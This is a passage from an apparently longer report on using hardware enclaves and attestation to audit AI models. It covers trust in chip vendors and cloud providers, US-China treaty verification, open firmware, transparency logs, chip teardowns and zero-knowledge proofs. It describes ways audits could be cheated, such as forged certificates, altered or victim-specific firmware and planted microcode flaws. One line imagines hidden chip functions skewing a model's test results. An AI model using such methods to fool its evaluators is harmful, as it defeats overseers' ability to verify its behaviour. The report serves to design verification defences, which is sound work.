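| Sign altered firmware | A real chip leaks data or reports false measurements | Sometimes, because altered firmware usually has a different hash |
| Publish wrong reference values | Verifiers accept firmware they should reject | Only if different customers get different values and compare them |
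| Fail to revoke a stolen key | Forged reports keep passing | Only after someone discovers the theft |
| Revoke a good chip's certificate | The audit can't start | Yes, immediately, though the reason may be unclear |
| Build a hidden function into the chip | Keys or data leak | Perhaps, by taking the chip apart |

The developer has to trust both the processor maker and the GPU maker, because either company's signing keys would be enough to steal the weights. With a false processor certificate, an attacker can fake the whole virtual machine. With a false GPU certificate, a dishonest host could attach a fake GPU to a genuine confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine would then set up an encrypted session with the fake GPU and send it the weights.

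*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that a manufacturer and a spy agency could add a fake enclave to a network, perhaps without anyone noticing, but that this wouldn't necessarily let them decrypt an enclave that was already running. The two sides of an audit can guard against a falsely certified enclave by putting the real chips' public keys on their list of approved machines. Recording serial numbers isn't enough, because a vendor could certify a second key under the same number. An AMD processor's key changes when its firmware does, so the two sides would have to record the new key after each update. The method also fails if the vendor kept a copy of the chip's internal secret.

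Altered firmware is harder to rule out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that firmware takes part in measuring itself, so a malicious version might hide its changes. The paper suggests removing the layers of a chip and scanning the memory that holds the first startup code.

A vendor could also plant a flaw that looks like an honest mistake. *Crypto x AI* describes the ÆPIC Leak, in which an error in a processor's microcode left old data where other software could read it. Attackers could exploit the error with software alone to steal secrets and forge attestation reports. If a vendor had planted such a flaw, researchers might find it but be unable to prove intent.

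### Whether cheating takes two companies

Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a hardware manufacturer would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees. The argument works well against one dishonest employee, because no single employee at Google or Intel can both open a server at Google and sign a certificate for Intel.

Confidential computing works less well against a cloud company as a whole. Attackers needed no help from Intel or AMD to carry out the memory-tapping attacks of 2025, or to exploit the software flaws that those companies have since fixed. The cloud company may also have its own code inside the enclave. According to ANSSI, cloud companies typically supply the first firmware that a confidential virtual machine runs, and in October 2025 none of them let customers check the machine's entire startup sequence. A dishonest cloud company could exploit such a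 gap without touching the chip.

The cloud company can also get around the chip if it stores the decryption key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a developer who keeps the key in the cloud company's own key service can no longer be sure that the company can't read the weights. The company could bypass the service's rules and decrypt the weights without using the enclave, so the developer should run the key service itself.

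Even an attack that needs both a chip vendor and a cloud company may take only one decision, because Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the largest Western cloud companies are all American. If the US government could legally compel both a vendor and a cloud company, neither would have to want to cheat or even know about the other's part.

Trask and colleagues concede that users have to trust the vendor's closed firmware, but they argue that an operator can't use it to target one victim because it is the same for every customer. That is true of an operator acting alone, but a vendor could sign a special version for a single machine. Some parts of a processor's firmware appear in its attestation report only as version numbers, and the special version could carry the usual number. NVIDIA's reports contain hashes, so a special version would need matching reference values or a way to falsify the measurements.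 In both cases the vendor would have to cooperate with whoever installed the firmware, which is the kind of collusion Trask and colleagues have in mind. That collusion is no harder just because the standard firmware is the same for every customer.

The argument is weakest when one company has several roles, as Google did in the Gemini trial. Google already had the weights, so only the evaluators needed protection, and they needed it from Google. Under Trask and colleagues' design, each participant should verify the report independently, without relying on a central service. The trial didn't follow that rule, so there is much less reason to think that Google would have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help to cheat.

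If AVERI had checked Intel's and NVIDIA's signatures itself, Google couldn't have invented a report, but it could still have hidden something in the operating system, which outsiders couldn't rebuild exactly. If AVERI had also been able to rebuild the operating system and inspect or restrict all of Google's model code, Google would have needed a vendor's help, an undiscovered flaw or a physical attack on its own server to deceive AVERI. The collusion argument would have applied only in that second case, and only if someone had been guarding the server.

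Google could have another role, because it designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists it among the companies that have built or announced enclaves for AI chips. If Google ran an audit of Gemini on TPUs, it would also be vouching for the chip that did most of the computation. An outside evaluator should therefore prefer NVIDIA's GPUs for such an audit, even if the TPUs were equally secure.

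### What each party has to believe

The table assumes that the audit runs in a commercial cloud, that each side verifies the reports itself and that both have approved the software.

| Party | About the processor vendor | About the GPU vendor | About the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | It hasn't certified false processors or lost its keys | It hasn't certified false GPUs, and its chips have no hidden way to leak weights | Its staff won't attack the server |
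| Domestic regulator | It won't help the developer forge a result | It won't help the developer, who may be a major customer, read the probes | It is independent of the developer |
| Foreign government | It would resist an order from its own government, or couldn't carry it out | The same | The same, unless the foreign government can help guard the server |
| Public | Its signature on the published result is genuine | Its GPUs ran the model correctly | It didn't tamper with the audit |

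A domestic regulator is in the easiest position because it may not have to rely on trust alone. With the right legal powers, it could demand a chip maker's firmware source code, question its engineers under oath and fine it if it helped a developer cheat. A foreign government usually can't do any of this.

Members of the public have no secrets at stake in the audit, but they can't check much of it themselves. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) proposes three levels of openness, depending on whether the company's own staff, outside experts or anyone can review a system and sign their findings. In a study of more than 800 non-experts, people trusted a system more at the higher levels. Adding a minute of explanation to an introductory video at least halved the rate of common misconceptions. The study measured how comfortable people felt,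 not how safe the system was. For an audit, a signed review by someone unconnected to the vendor or the developer would matter more than public comfort.

### When the overseer is a rival state

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a GPU the company sold in China. According to the regulator, as quoted by TRT World (2025), US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips already included mature technology for tracking, location and remote shutdown. The regulator cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips* reports that it demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

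NVIDIA immediately denied the allegation, then published a longer reply in English and Chinese. The reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, states that NVIDIA's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors." According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, the company also urged US policymakers to drop proposals for tracking or disabling chips, calling such features a gift to hackers.

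NVIDIA may well be telling the truth. The regulator alleged tracking and remote shutdown, which are different from leaking a model's weights or forging a report. Trade politics may also have played a part, since the summons came about two weeks after the US government let NVIDIA resume H20 sales to China. But NVIDIA couldn't have settled the matter with attestation, because NVIDIA itself would have signed the evidence. If Congress passed a law requiring hidden or remote controls, the company's objections would make little difference.

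The US government also influences whom NVIDIA sells to. *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relays a report that NVIDIA cut its list of approved customers after pressure from Washington over smuggling. NVIDIA reportedly sent inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine. A Chinese official deciding whether to rely on NVIDIA in a treaty would notice how the company responds to pressure, even though this is ordinary export enforcement and doesn't suggest that NVIDIA would forge a signature. The official might also worry that Washington could order NVIDIA to revoke the certificates of GPUs in China during an audit.

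If the US and China agreed to audit each other's models, China might fear that NVIDIA's GPUs would leak a Chinese developer's weights, and the US might not believe a favorable result signed by Huawei. Gloria Z, a MIRI fellow, concludes that a treaty probably couldn't rely only on vendors based in one country.

The alternatives to American accelerators are much less proven. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* names two companies outside the US, Huawei and the British chip designer Graphcore, that had implemented or announced some form of confidential computing by 2025, but it doesn't distinguish working products from plans. Nobody seems to have published independent speed tests, attacks or trial audits for either company's enclaves comparable to those for NVIDIA's. On present evidence, neither is an equal substitute for NVIDIA's, although Huawei's would be the obvious one to test first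 for an agreement that included China.

Buying from a foreign brand doesn't guarantee a separate supply chain, because two competing accelerators might be made in the same factory or use memory from the same supplier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that users of a shared data center would need confidence in every company that could have tampered with its chips, including NVIDIA, Intel, the manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron.

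The two-enclave layout could reduce the problem. The target model would run on chips that the developer's government trusts, and the auditing agent on chips that the overseer's government trusts. This would give the developer less reason to fear for its weights and the overseer less reason to fear for the agent's notes. But the overseer would still have to send prompts to the developer's preferred chips and trust the answers.

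### Positions on how far to trust the chips

ANSSI puts manufacturers, their suppliers and anyone powerful enough to coerce them in one class of attacker, and notes that confidential computing isn't claimed to stop any of them. The agency has certified several simpler trusted execution environments under Common Criteria, an international system for evaluating security products, but none of those could prove to a remote user what software it was running. As of October 2025, Common Criteria had no standard set of requirements for that feature, and none of the AMD, Arm or Intel platforms that offer it had been evaluated under Common Criteria. ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines where available, because they make some attacks harder, but it doesn't want customers to treat them as sufficient on their own.

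In a 2025 paper, Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic accept that developers inherit vendor risks with the hardware, including planted flaws and stolen attestation keys. They recommend installing fixes quickly and, for models that need the strongest security, employing experts to look for unknown flaws. This is good advice against mistakes, but a competent spy agency would try to plant a flaw that those experts wouldn't find. The paper also says that no single party should control how the enclave's software is built, because the others would then have to trust that party. The same reasoning applies to a vendor's closed firmware, which only the vendor can build.

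RAND, an American research organization, has published two quite different assessments. Its security guide for AI developers, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, is short and favorable, and doesn't discuss whether to trust the vendor. The guide repeats a claim by Vaultody, a company that safeguards digital assets, that hardware enclaves can't be tampered with, even by someone with physical access. The attacks of 2025 show that this is wrong for current server processors.

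*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, is far more skeptical. It cites Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. It predicts that without a major effort, checks built into AI chips will probably have unfixable flaws, though it says existing chips might turn out to be secure enough. It estimates that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion. The guide is for organizations choosing security products, while the working paper considers states determined to cheat, so treaty negotiators should give the working paper much more weight.

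Gloria Z, writing personally and not for MIRI, is more hopeful than the working paper but calls the vendors' control over chip keys the biggest unanswered question. Companies already sell private AI services that run in enclaves, and Gloria Z expects their customers to push for hardware that outsiders can check. Customers seem likely to push for checks on software and ordinary security flaws, but less likely to do so for keys, because few people who want private chats will pay more for protection against a chip maker working with its own government. Gloria Z acknowledges that companies gain little by defending against such extreme adversaries.

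### Open firmware and public logs

Intel has gone furthest in opening its code. According to the *Transparency Framework* paper, the software modules behind TDX are open source and well documented, and outsiders can rebuild them exactly. AMD had also published firmware for SEV, but without basic documentation. Trask and colleagues say that outsiders still can't rebuild the lowest layers of either company's processors. NVIDIA's GPU firmware remains secret, which leaves a larger gap in an audit. If NVIDIA won't publish it, reviewers chosen by both sides could read it under a nondisclosure agreement and sign the hash of the version they approve.

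Some groups have also opened the designs of security hardware. Gloria Z cites OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that such designs have reached commercial products, including Chromebooks. These designs cover only the small part of a chip that stores keys and checks firmware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says open-source processors are far slower than the best AI chips, so an open design can't replace the GPU. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping security functions on separate trusted hardware, which would also avoid slowing the AI chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that an open root of trust could be a decoy, so the two sides would have to confirm that this separate hardware controlled the GPU.

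An open design doesn't settle who creates the keys. A physically unclonable function might solve this problem by deriving a key from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody chose and that are hard to copy. The two sides could record the matching public key when they inspected the chip, and the vendor would have no list of secret keys that could leak. Current data-center GPUs would need a redesign to rely on this method alone.

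The vendor also doesn't have to be the only one who approves firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests revoking the vendor's approval key and letting the overseer approve firmware instead. A developer would probably object, since the overseer could then sign firmware that leaked the weights. Requiring signatures from both sides would be fairer, but NVIDIA would have to build this into its GPUs.

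Public logs would need less new hardware. A vendor would publish the hash of every firmware version it signed in a log that nobody could secretly edit, and verifiers would reject any version missing from it. A version made for one victim would either fail the check or be visible to everyone. Vendors could also log device certificates, which would expose two keys certified for the same serial number. Web browsers already use a similar system for website certificates. However, a log can't show that a version is harmless, and it doesn't help if a chip reports the wrong hash. Some processor components appear in the reports only as version numbers, so vendors would first have to add their hashes.

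### Other vendors' chips and closed rooms

Repeating an audit on a second vendor's hardware makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose the first vendor's system fails with probability $p$ and the second's with probability $q$, independently of each other. A false result gets through only if both fail, but either failure could expose the weights:

$$P(\text{false result}) = pq, \qquad P(\text{leak}) = 1-(1-p)(1-q)$$

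If both probabilities are 5%, the chance of a false result is 0.25% and the chance of a leak is 9.75%. The 0.25% figure would be too low if the two vendors answer to the same government or use the same factory, because their failures wouldn't be independent.

The developer would also have to convert its code for the second vendor's chips. The same weights can produce slightly different numbers on the two vendors' chips, so the two sides would need to agree beforehand how large a difference was acceptable. A hidden function that changed results only slightly could go unnoticed, but one that made a dangerous model refuse every dangerous request would be hard to miss.

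To protect the weights, the two sides could put the hardware in a room designed to stop data getting out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes small "trusted clusters" in which the overseer supplies and secures the computers, while the developer controls everything that enters or leaves. The developer would block wires and radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information the overseer could take away. A chip with a hidden function for stealing weights would then have nowhere to send them. The developer should also keep or destroy the hardware afterwards, in case a chip had stored something.

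A closed room doesn't prevent a chip from falsifying a result. Adding a second vendor's hardware would guard against that, and the room would limit the extra risk of a leak. This combination looks like the most practical approach for rival governments using current chips, although it gives up much of the convenience that made enclaves attractive.

### Taking chips apart

Inspectors can check a chip's design by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope, which destroys the chip. Modern chips can have up to 100 layers, with features a few nanometers wide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes checking that the physical layout matches the one the vendor disclosed and that this layout corresponds to the claimed circuit. Someone then has to check that the circuit has no hidden function.

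If a vendor has changed only a fraction $f$ of its chips, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of $n$ is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

assuming inspectors always recognize a changed chip. With 1% of chips changed, they would need to examine 299 to have a 95% chance of finding one. At the $30,000 per H100 that the working paper uses, the chips alone would cost about $9 million. A government could afford that. Sampling would be nearly useless against a vendor that altered a single GPU and made sure it reached the audit, unless the two sides picked the audit's GPUs at random from a large stock.

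Sampling works better when a hidden function is in every chip, because inspecting one chip is enough, but the vendor would have to disclose its design. Inspectors could save time by examining only the security components, or by removing layers from several chips at once. The *Transparency Framework* paper says no method appears able to check hardware against a design at scale and with the certainty of a software rebuild. It describes a partial measure by Apple, which takes high-resolution images of the hardware for its private AI servers during manufacturing and has a third party oversee checks at its data centers.

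### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing the weights. Anyone could check the proof mathematically, so nobody would need to rely on a chip maker's signature. Gloria Z says that such proofs slow a model down by several orders of magnitude. At 1,000 times slower, a test of 12,000 prompts that normally takes 22 minutes on one B300 would take about 15 days. A larger target model or a long investigation by an agent would take far longer.

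The developer would normally create the proof, so it would see the prompts. Hiding them would require another technique, such as homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that the technique wasn't mature enough for models of the size and speed that AI services need.

Proofs could be useful sooner as spot checks. Before the audit, the developer would publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which would fix them without revealing them. The enclave would run the full test in secret. The overseer would then reveal ten randomly chosen prompts, and the developer would prove that the committed weights give the same answers as in the test. At the same 1,000-fold slowdown, proving ten answers would take about as much computing as running 10,000 prompts normally. Those ten prompts would no longer be secret,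 but the overseer could catch a chip maker that had helped the developer substitute a different model for the whole test. It would probably miss a substitution that affected only a few answers.
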